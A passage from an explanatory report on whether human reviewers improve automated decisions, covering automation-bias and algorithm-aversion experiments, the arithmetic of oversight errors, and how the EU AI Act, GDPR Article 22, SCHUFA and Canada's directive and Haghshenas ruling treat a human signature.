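In the best-known early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right. Half of the students also had an automated aid that usually alerted them to problems but sometimes failed. When the aid missed a problem, those students noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Failing to notice a problem that the aid missed is an error of omission. The aid also gave some wrong instructions, and students made errors of commission by following about two-thirds of them even though the gauges contradicted them.

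Specialists make errors of commission too. The clearest estimate in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

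Advice from language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases with optional access to ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the tool. Those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

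Neither of these medical experiments compared wrong advice with no advice, so the help from correct advice may account for part of each gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Some participants would therefore have done better without the tool in the cases it got wrong.

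The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. The second finding supports showing the caseworker the matched income record beside the payslip instead of behind three menus.

### When people ignore good advice

The largest recent experiment on professionals found nearly the opposite problem. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They did the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, partly because of the AI Act's oversight requirement.

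The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those in human resources tried to "hire" people who were good at the sums, and those in banking tried to "lend" to people who would repay the most. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

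The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a companion conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

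This independence did not improve their decisions. Professionals without AI chose about as well as random selection would have, and those with it did no better. Bankers using the generic model chose applicants who repaid 110 units on average, but would have got 120 by following every recommendation. In hiring, the figures were 60 and 65 correct sums. The researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so the advice may have been less useful than these gaps suggest.

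Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team that ran the project, said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". But the discriminatory model still influenced them. Without AI, the professionals leaned towards women on average, and the generic model moved their choices towards men and away from Italians. The conference paper describes the overall result as discrimination against women, while the later report finds that reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals. The professionals therefore lost most of the benefit of the model's accuracy while still adopting some of its discrimination.

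Doctors also underuse good advice from AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and conventional resources and the others with conventional resources alone. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher described an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists gave too little weight to an AI tool's reading of X-rays. In a related experiment, fact-checkers underused AI mainly because they were overconfident about their own information.

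Radiologists have thus both followed wrong suggestions about mammograms and underweighted useful ones about X-rays. These results are compatible, because people who cannot tell when advice is wrong can give it too little weight on average and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls the missing skill "trust calibration", which means matching one's scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendation. An overseer with poor calibration gains little from being told to trust the system more or less.

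### Advice that fits what people already believe

People may also accept advice selectively, following it when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence and separated it from automation bias in a set of Dutch experiments, which Gaudeul and colleagues build on.

Participants in these experiments saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, as they would have if they deferred to machines in particular. A second experiment had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the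 source of the advice again made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then ran the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and officials' alertness might fade over time.

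The Dutch test of automation bias is stricter than the AI Act's definition. It measures whether people trust an algorithm more than they would trust a human giving the same advice, while Article 14 is about whether they rely on the algorithm too much. Someone who accepts bad advice from any source would show no automation bias on the Dutch test, even though the teacher is no better off.

Green and Chen (2019) earlier found a pattern like selective adherence in an online experiment on predicting defendants' behaviour. Participants did worse than a risk-assessment tool even when they could see its predictions, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the tool's. Seeing the tool's scores also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. Professionals' own preferences also influenced their decisions in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. German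 professionals remained biased against Italian applicants even when they used the fair model, which ignored nationality.

In some settings, however, people readily adopt a system's bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled each candidate's race. Participants chose once without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, and their choices mirrored the bias. A likely reason is that, with equal credentials, participants had little else to go on. Many real shortlists also include similarly qualified candidates, and a recruiter who accepts a biased recommendation between two of them will not feel that they have ignored any evidence.

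### Hotline staff who caught errors

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a software fault. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk-scoring tool in August 2016 for staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect. These call workers decide whether to "screen in" a case, which means sending someone to investigate. The tool uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough risk that the child will be removed from home, it marks the case as a mandatory screen-in, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

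After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of its inputs, for example by treating a family's history as blank. Many of the displayed scores were therefore wrong, most of them only slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

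Staff did use the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. But they did not follow the scores blindly:

- They overrode the mandatory label in 34% of all the cases that carried it, and in 43% of those that carried it by mistake.
- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others.
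- When social workers visited the families in that range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for only 15% of the rest.

The last result suggests that the call workers had recognised real risk rather than agreeing with the corrected score by chance. They were noticeably better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Even with the mandatory label, they followed 57% of the mistaken flags.

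De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several likely reasons for this success. Call workers heard the call and could look up the underlying records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as blank. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Nobody expected them to always follow the score, because it was only one of the things they had to consider. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, so they cannot say which mattered most.

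The study also shows a limit of case-by-case review. Staff corrected for the fault in many cases, but apparently nobody on the hotline realised that the tool itself was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think call workers might have realised this if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, but they add that staff might then have trusted this summary and stopped opening the original records. In terms of Article 14, these overseers could override an output but were poorly placed to detect a malfunction.

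*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more recent field trial that also found no sign of uncritical copying. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a language model's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that physicians were not pasting in the model's assessments. It provides less evidence about whether they would catch a wrong one, since the notes would also look alike if the model mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

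### How an overseer can add errors

Even an overseer who is much better than chance at spotting errors can make decisions worse overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefits tool again gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and a caseworker reviews every case.

- She catches 40% of the tool's errors, which removes 20 and leaves 30.
- She also wrongly reverses 5% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 47.5 errors on average.
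- The total is 77.5, or about 78 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed anything.

Since the caseworker corrects 20 errors, she reduces the total only if she wrongly reverses fewer than 20 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 2.1%. Even if she caught all 50 of the tool's errors, reversing 5% of the correct outputs would leave 47.5 wrong decisions, hardly fewer than before.

The limit depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool's error rate is *e* and the overseer catches a share *c* of its errors, oversight reduces errors only if she wrongly reverses less than *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) of the correct outputs. The table gives this limit for an overseer who catches 40% of errors.

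| Tool's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Wrongful reversals must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 80 | 10% |

Oversight is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when the tool is poor. As a provider improves its model, a caseworker with unchanged habits can go from reducing errors to increasing them. This is in some tension with the AI Act, which uses overseers mainly for the risks that remain in an already accurate system. Such overseers would need to override its outputs rarely and correctly.

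A count of errors treats every mistake as equally bad, which few people would accept for benefits. Suppose all 1,000 outputs in the example are recommended refusals. The caseworker then grants the benefit to 20 people who would have been wrongly refused, but also pays 47.5 who are not entitled to it. Her review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which seems quite likely for a disability benefit.

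Few agencies know what share of a system's errors their staff catch or what share of its correct outputs they reverse, and they cannot work out either rate from an override log alone. AESIA's forced-error mode would give an estimate of the first. To estimate the second, an agency would also have to mix in outputs it knows to be correct and count how many of them staff reverse. Otherwise, a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

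The hotline figures cannot fill this gap. Call workers overrode a third of all mandatory labels, but many of those overrides may have been right even when the score was calculated correctly, because the caller had told the worker something that was not in the records.

### Which remedies work?

Both rules rely, to different degrees, on warning and training people, explaining outputs to them, and letting them override those outputs. The evidence that these measures work is uneven.

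In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who used the generic model received quite a strong warning, though about discrimination rather than automation bias. They learned in advance that the model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those who used the fair model learned that it avoided this. Yet Gaudeul and colleagues found that both groups followed their model equally often and rated it as equally fair. Everybody received one message or the other, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without a message, but it does show that people can receive accurate information about a system's bias and not act on it.

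More specific warnings may work better. In a personnel selection experiment cited by Laux and Ruschemeier, researchers told some participants that the system could make errors and reminded others that they were responsible for the decision. Those warned about errors checked the information more thoroughly, and thorough checking was associated with better choices. The reminder about responsibility did not have this effect. For the benefits tool, warning caseworkers that it often misjudges self-employed applicants is probably more useful than reminding them that the decision is theirs.

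In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants began with an Implicit Association Test, a disputed measure of unconscious social bias. This supports the general idea behind Article 14(4)(b), that making people aware of a bias can reduce it. But the test concerns attitudes to groups of people, so it may not help people catch a wrong income figure.

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, far more training than many caseworkers are likely to receive, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without removing it, but the result counts against the assumption that a general course is enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest instead teaching new staff to find and interpret the original records themselves. Experienced call workers already had this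 skill, so they could check the score against those records. Nobody has yet shown that a course can replace their experience.

Experiments support the concern that explanations can raise trust in a faulty system. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the company Okoone, describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed entries to an innovation contest. A written rationale made a language model's recommendation more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

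*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) examined the situation in which a human overseer should be most valuable, when the person has relevant knowledge that the AI lacks. Participants predicted whether candidates should be hired, using ten past hiring decisions as a guide. The researchers designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people with the same information, but less accurate than people who also had the extra knowledge. Showing the AI's reasoning raised trust but led people to make less use of that knowledge.

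Participants in that study had to record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and they earned money for each correct answer, both before and after seeing it. The researchers chose this order to rule out that people were using the AI to avoid thinking. So hiding the recommendation until a caseworker has entered her own view, a popular approach and one of the designs for the benefits tool, does not guarantee that she will stick to that view when she should. It may still help in other ways, for example by leaving a record of her initial view.

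Explanations can still be useful, since an overseer who cannot interpret a score can hardly question it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes only that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

People need the power to override a system in order to correct it, but they often fail to use that power well. The radiologists, the Pakistani physicians and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were all free to reject any recommendation. At the hotline, each override of a mandatory label needed a supervisor's approval, and staff still overrode a third of these labels. The approval requirement may have discouraged some justified overrides, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the scores.

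De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that having some control over an algorithm reduces people's aversion to using it, so the power to override might make a caseworker more likely to accept good advice as well as to reject bad advice. They also cite evidence that holding people socially accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias. This seems slightly at odds with the personnel experiment, in which a reminder about responsibility failed. Perhaps people respond when they expect to have to justify a decision to somebody, but not when they only read on a screen that the decision is theirs.

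Guidance and feedback could help people oversee AI, but this is not well established. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, participants asked for clearer advice on when to override and complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance, but the experiment did not test any of these measures. Feedback would be hard to arrange in a benefits office, because a wrongly refused applicant who never appeals looks the same in the records as one who was rightly refused.

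### From short experiments to real caseloads

Most of these experiments do not reproduce the conditions of an official with a caseload. The European professionals made 12 choices and the physicians worked through six cases, while a caseworker might review 40 files a day for years. Over that time she may become tired or complacent and rely on the tool more, or she may keep seeing the same mistake and rely on it less. Researchers cannot tell which happens from a task that takes an hour.

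Errors are also much more common in the laboratory than in real use. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and researchers need rates like this to get measurable results from so few participants. If a real tool is wrong in one case in 100, its overseer has less practice at spotting errors and more reason to stop looking. Laboratory figures could therefore overstate the share of rare errors that people catch.

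Experiments may also understate what officials can do. The European professionals had to predict how strangers would do at sums, and saw only the six characteristics that the AI could also see. Without letters, phone calls or interview notes to draw on, probably nobody could have added much to the model's prediction. Several of the professionals said in interviews that they were best at judging a person's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them show, though the fact-checkers' overconfidence is a reason to be cautious about such claims. Asking overseers how they use a system is not much help either, because Gaudeul and colleagues found no relation between how much professionals said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

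The hotline study avoids most of these problems because its subjects were trained staff making real decisions about children. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they hear a genuine allegation of abuse than when they read an invented one. But the study covers only the first 17 months of one tool's use in one workplace. As staff who remember working without the score leave, their replacements may be less able to notice when the score is wrong.

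Employers also affect oversight. In the interviews, the European professionals saw themselves as representing their company's point of view, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An experiment has no employer who sets targets, so it may miss much of the pressure on a caseworker whose supervisor dislikes exceptions. This pressure could lead her to follow the tool or, in an office that wants to cut spending, to override it only when it recommends paying.

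### Reasons for oversight besides accuracy

There could be reasons to keep a person involved even if reviewing a system's outputs never reduced errors. Procedural fairness, one of the aims of Canada's directive, includes giving people a chance to be heard. Somebody who has lost a benefit may reasonably want an official to consider their circumstances and answer for the decision. Green criticizes oversight policies but acknowledges that justice in individual cases can require human judgment, because fixed rules cannot adapt to unforeseen situations.

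Some of these purposes also conflict with the aim of rarely overriding the system. A caseworker who listens to applicants will sometimes make an exception that an accuracy test counts as a mistake. Whether the exception is a mistake depends on what the benefit is for, and comparing it with past decisions may not settle that.

Researchers would need different measures to assess oversight on these grounds, such as whether applicants could present new facts, whether the official considered those facts and whether applicants understood the result. The experiments on overseers mostly count correct answers or compare how people treat different groups. They give good reason to doubt that adding a caseworker will make the benefits tool more accurate, but they do not measure what an applicant loses without a caseworker to talk to.

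## Is a human signature enough for the courts and regulators?

In the EU, a decision remains subject to data-protection law if the person who signs it only confirms what the software produced. Canada's Federal Court has been more willing to accept a signature. In several immigration cases, it has found that an officer made the decision, and has then considered only whether the process was fair and the result reasonable. Under either approach, people affected by a decision will struggle to find out how carefully anyone read their files.

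### Enforcing Article 14

Once the high-risk requirements apply, they will be enforced by national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already takes unsafe toys and appliances off the market. For migration, law enforcement and the courts, each member state must give the task to its data protection authority or to a body with comparable independence. An authority can demand a provider's documentation and order the provider to correct or withdraw a system. If the Toronto firm's screen made the income record hard to find, the authority could require a redesign even if no one had yet lost a benefit.

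Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties, including those under Article 14, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to deployers that breach Article 26. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so if the Toronto firm qualified as one and had a turnover of €40 million, it would risk at most €1.2 million. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so the Lisbon agency might face no fine for giving the task to untrained caseworkers.

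Under Article 85, the woman who lost her benefit can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle her to a ruling on her case, a reversal of the refusal, or compensation.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 is more useful to her. It covers most Annex III systems, but she can use it only if she considers the decision's effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A caseworker's signature does not remove this right. The agency might have to tell her that the tool found undeclared income and recommended a refusal, which could be enough to show her that the income belonged to someone else. It would not obviously have to tell her whether the caseworker had opened her payslips.

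### Enforcing Canada's directive

Under the 2023 text of the directive, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The details are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Framework for the Management of Compliance* (2010), which describes four grades of response:

- **Suasion.** Officials discuss the problem, largely informally.
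- **Consent.** The department makes a documented commitment to fix it.
- **Counteraction.** The government imposes corrective measures after cooperation has failed.
- **Restraint.** Institutions or individuals lose the authority to act. The Treasury Board might suspend an institution's operations, for example, or an official might lose their job.

The framework separates honest mistakes, which call for measures such as training, from culpable conduct, which can lead to discipline. The deputy head normally responds first, weighing the harm, the department's record and whether anyone meant to break the rule. But the deputy head also approves Level III systems, so if Ottawa's caseworkers were signing refusals without reading them, the person who approved the tool would be the first to judge how serious this was. Treasury Board officials can ask for an audit or refer the matter to the Auditor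 General, who is independent of the department.

None of these measures reopens a refusal or pays a claimant anything, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to tell clients how to challenge a decision. If other appeals fail or do not exist, clients can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official's decision was lawful.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the word "solely"

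Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, might stop the Lisbon agency from letting its tool decide alone, although Article 14 of the AI Act does not. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

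An agency that refuses benefits would normally need the exception for decisions authorised by law. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice judgment generally known as SCHUFA, the safeguards must then include at least the right to human intervention, to put one's own view and to challenge the decision. So even where the law permits full automation, a refused applicant can demand human intervention afterwards. Canada's directive instead requires human involvement before the decision is made at Levels III and IV.

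Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, the agency can't escape Article 22 just by having a caseworker click "confirm", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human involvement has to be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. Academics use the term "quasi-automation" for a process in which a human formally decides but in practice only confirms the machine's output.

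In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 in this way to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

The test overlaps with Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires the Lisbon caseworker to have authority and competence. Under the guidelines, it also depends on whether she actually considers the payslips and the income record. With four minutes per file, she may manage this for simple claims but not for complicated ones, so the same office could make some decisions that meet the test and others that don't on the same day.

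A company that breaches Article 22 can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, more than for a breach of Article 14. If the human involvement is real, Article 22 does not apply, so the applicant also loses the article's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. That makes sense if a caseworker has already weighed her evidence. But the Lisbon agency can also lighten its legal duties by adding a caseworker, so it has an incentive to describe that caseworker's work as thorough.

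### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice considered what happens when software produces a score and another organisation acts on it. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After it supplied negative information about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but refused on grounds of trade secrecy to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

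If that last argument were correct, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender had never seen the calculation. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she took the commissioner to court in Wiesbaden. A complaint under the GDPR leads to a decision that a court can review in full, unlike a complaint under the AI Act.

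The Court of Justice worked through the three conditions of Article 22:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court read the term broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed this for the score itself.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that, when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases.

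The judges concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. They also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if no individual invokes it.

The ruling did not outlaw credit scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. The judges there had serious doubts because the German provision regulated the use of a score, not its creation.

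The court set no percentage for how strongly the human must rely on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the judges took the description of lenders' practice from the Wiesbaden court. In another case the evidence might be less one-sided. If caseworkers refused 97% of the applicants whom the benefits tool marked for refusal, that would look much like the lenders' behaviour, but careful caseworkers would do the same with a tool that was right 97% of the time. The figure would therefore count for more under SCHUFA, which concerns the score's role in the outcome, than under the regulators' test, which concerns what the reviewer did.

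It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The judges stressed that three parties were involved and that the lender lacked the information OQ wanted. If the Lisbon agency runs the tool itself, it both produces the recommendation and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. The reasoning about circumvention still applies, and a court could reach the same result through the regulators' test.

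In February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed the trade-secrecy problem in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. This ruling would have put OQ in a much better position, but it concerns automated decisions, so an agency can still try to avoid it by showing that a person really decided.

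### The proposed change to Article 22

As of December 2026, Article 22 has not changed since the court decided SCHUFA. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it, in a part of the Digital Omnibus package separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July. The proposal would have reworded the article to say that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

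The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, resisted this part. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that apparently dropped the new structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, confirms that a later draft kept the prohibition, and adds a clarification about contracts. Under the May wording (Council of the EU, 2026), a company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. The clarification would help an online lender more than a welfare office, which does not decide claims under a contract.

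The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026) expects this to happen in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The prohibition will probably survive, given the governments' position, but Parliament has yet to vote.

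### Haghshenas: when an officer signed

Canada's Federal Court faced a similar complaint in *Haghshenas v. Canada* in 2023. A visa officer in Ankara had refused a man a work permit because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA), the man argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence software called Chinook.

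Justice Brown disagreed. He accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence" but found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it, according to the passage reproduced on BC Injury Law, a lawyer's blog. He therefore called the use of artificial intelligence irrelevant. The court's task was to decide from the record whether the decision was reasonable, and to do otherwise would "elevate process over substance", he wrote, as quoted by CILA.

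The judge found that a person had made the decision, so he did not have to consider one that software had written and a person had merely signed. BC Injury Law therefore goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that AI may write a decision affecting someone's rights. *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Torkin Manes, lists how far a tribunal may delegate its authority to AI as one of the unresolved questions.

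The case is also a weak test because Chinook apparently only displays information. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* relays IRCC's description of it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that presents information from the department's case system in a more convenient form. IRCC says it uses no AI for decision-making, contains no decision-making algorithm and makes no recommendations. Separate software automatically approves some visitors' eligibility. If IRCC is right, the applicant was objecting to a spreadsheet tool, but he had no straightforward way to check, and even the judge described it as artificial intelligence.

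Later challenges have fared no better on this point. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes a case in which a woman noticed that the decisions on her application and her relatives' were largely the same. The court replied that the decisions rested on the same documents and that differing reasons would have been more troubling. It dismissed her concerns about the Chinook software as speculation without "clear evidence", citing four 2023 rulings that using Chinook is not presumed to be a problem in itself. In *Mehrara*, decided in 2024, the applicants had been refused a study permit and visas. According to the Administrative Law Matters blog post *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that ruling entitles people to know "not much at all" about such tools.

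The European and Canadian judgments do not directly contradict each other. The Court of Justice was interpreting a law that prohibits a type of decision, so it had to ask what had actually produced the refusal. The Federal Court had no such prohibition to apply and used the general standards of administrative law. The evidence also differed. In SCHUFA, a court had found that low scores almost always led to refusals, whereas nobody in Haghshenas had shown that Chinook produced a score.

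A Canadian applicant with proof that officers almost always followed a recommendation to refuse would have a stronger case than Mr Haghshenas had. She could argue that the officer had handed over a power that Parliament gave to a person. But if a court read Justice Brown's words as broadly as possible, a reasonable result would stand however the officer reached it.

That position has some merit, because if the record supports a refusal, sending the file back because the officer relied on software may only produce the same refusal six months later. But reasonableness review allows more than one acceptable answer. An officer who read the file properly might have granted the permit, and the court would have upheld that too.

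### What weight does the directive have in court?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Foundation Framework for Treasury Board Policies* traces the Board's power to issue such instruments to the Financial Administration Act and more than 20 other statutes. The directive therefore has a legal basis, but that does not make it a law that a claimant can enforce.

Canadian courts give some weight to official instructions of this kind. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court treated immigration guidelines as a useful indicator of a reasonable decision, and it set aside a decision that had departed from them in refusing humanitarian relief from deportation. In *Agraira* (2013), it accepted that published guidelines can create a legitimate expectation about procedure if they are clear, unambiguous and unqualified. A person with such an expectation can demand the promised procedure, but not a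 particular result.

Suppose the Ottawa department rated the benefits tool at Level III, published the assessment and then let the tool refuse claims on its own. A claimant could argue that the government had publicly committed to having a human make the final decision. The department might reply that the directive is an instruction to officials, not a promise to the public. Her argument seems stronger, because the requirement is specific and the department itself published the rating. A court that agreed with her could send her claim to a caseworker.

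If a caseworker had signed the refusal without reading the file, the directive would help the applicant much less, because the 2023 text does not specify how the human must decide. The directive does not promise a human decision to applicants assessed with IRCC's Level II systems. Applicants processed with Chinook would face an earlier obstacle, because IRCC says the tool neither makes nor recommends decisions, which on the department's own approach would exempt it from an impact assessment.

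### What an affected person can prove

Proving that a decision was wrong is often easier than proving that nobody reviewed it. The woman assessed on another person's income can produce her payslips and point to the wrong date of birth. In Ottawa, she could, without mentioning the software, ask a court to find the refusal unreasonable because it ignored evidence in the file. The man refused in Ankara had no such proof, because an officer's doubt about whether somebody will go home is a judgment, and a careful refusal may use the same two sentences as a careless one.

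To show that an overseer did not look, several records could help.

| Record | What it could show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access log of the case file | Whether anyone opened the payslips before signing | The agency's own software may not record it |
| The tool's outputs and staff decisions | How often staff depart from recommendations | One applicant sees only her own case |
| The officer's notes | Which facts the officer considered | Standard wording fits any file |
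| Working screen or spreadsheet | What the officer had in view | The department may not keep it |
| Staffing figures and targets | How many minutes each file gets | They are not the applicant's personal data |

The access log is probably the best of these for a single case. Proving automation bias usually takes many decisions, but one log entry can show that a caseworker signed after 30 seconds and never opened the document that contradicted the tool. Article 12 of the AI Act does not clearly require such an entry. It requires logs of the system's operation, and it expressly requires a record of the people who verified the result only for remote biometric identification. Logs must be kept for at least six months, so someone who discovers the mistake a year later may find that they no longer exist.

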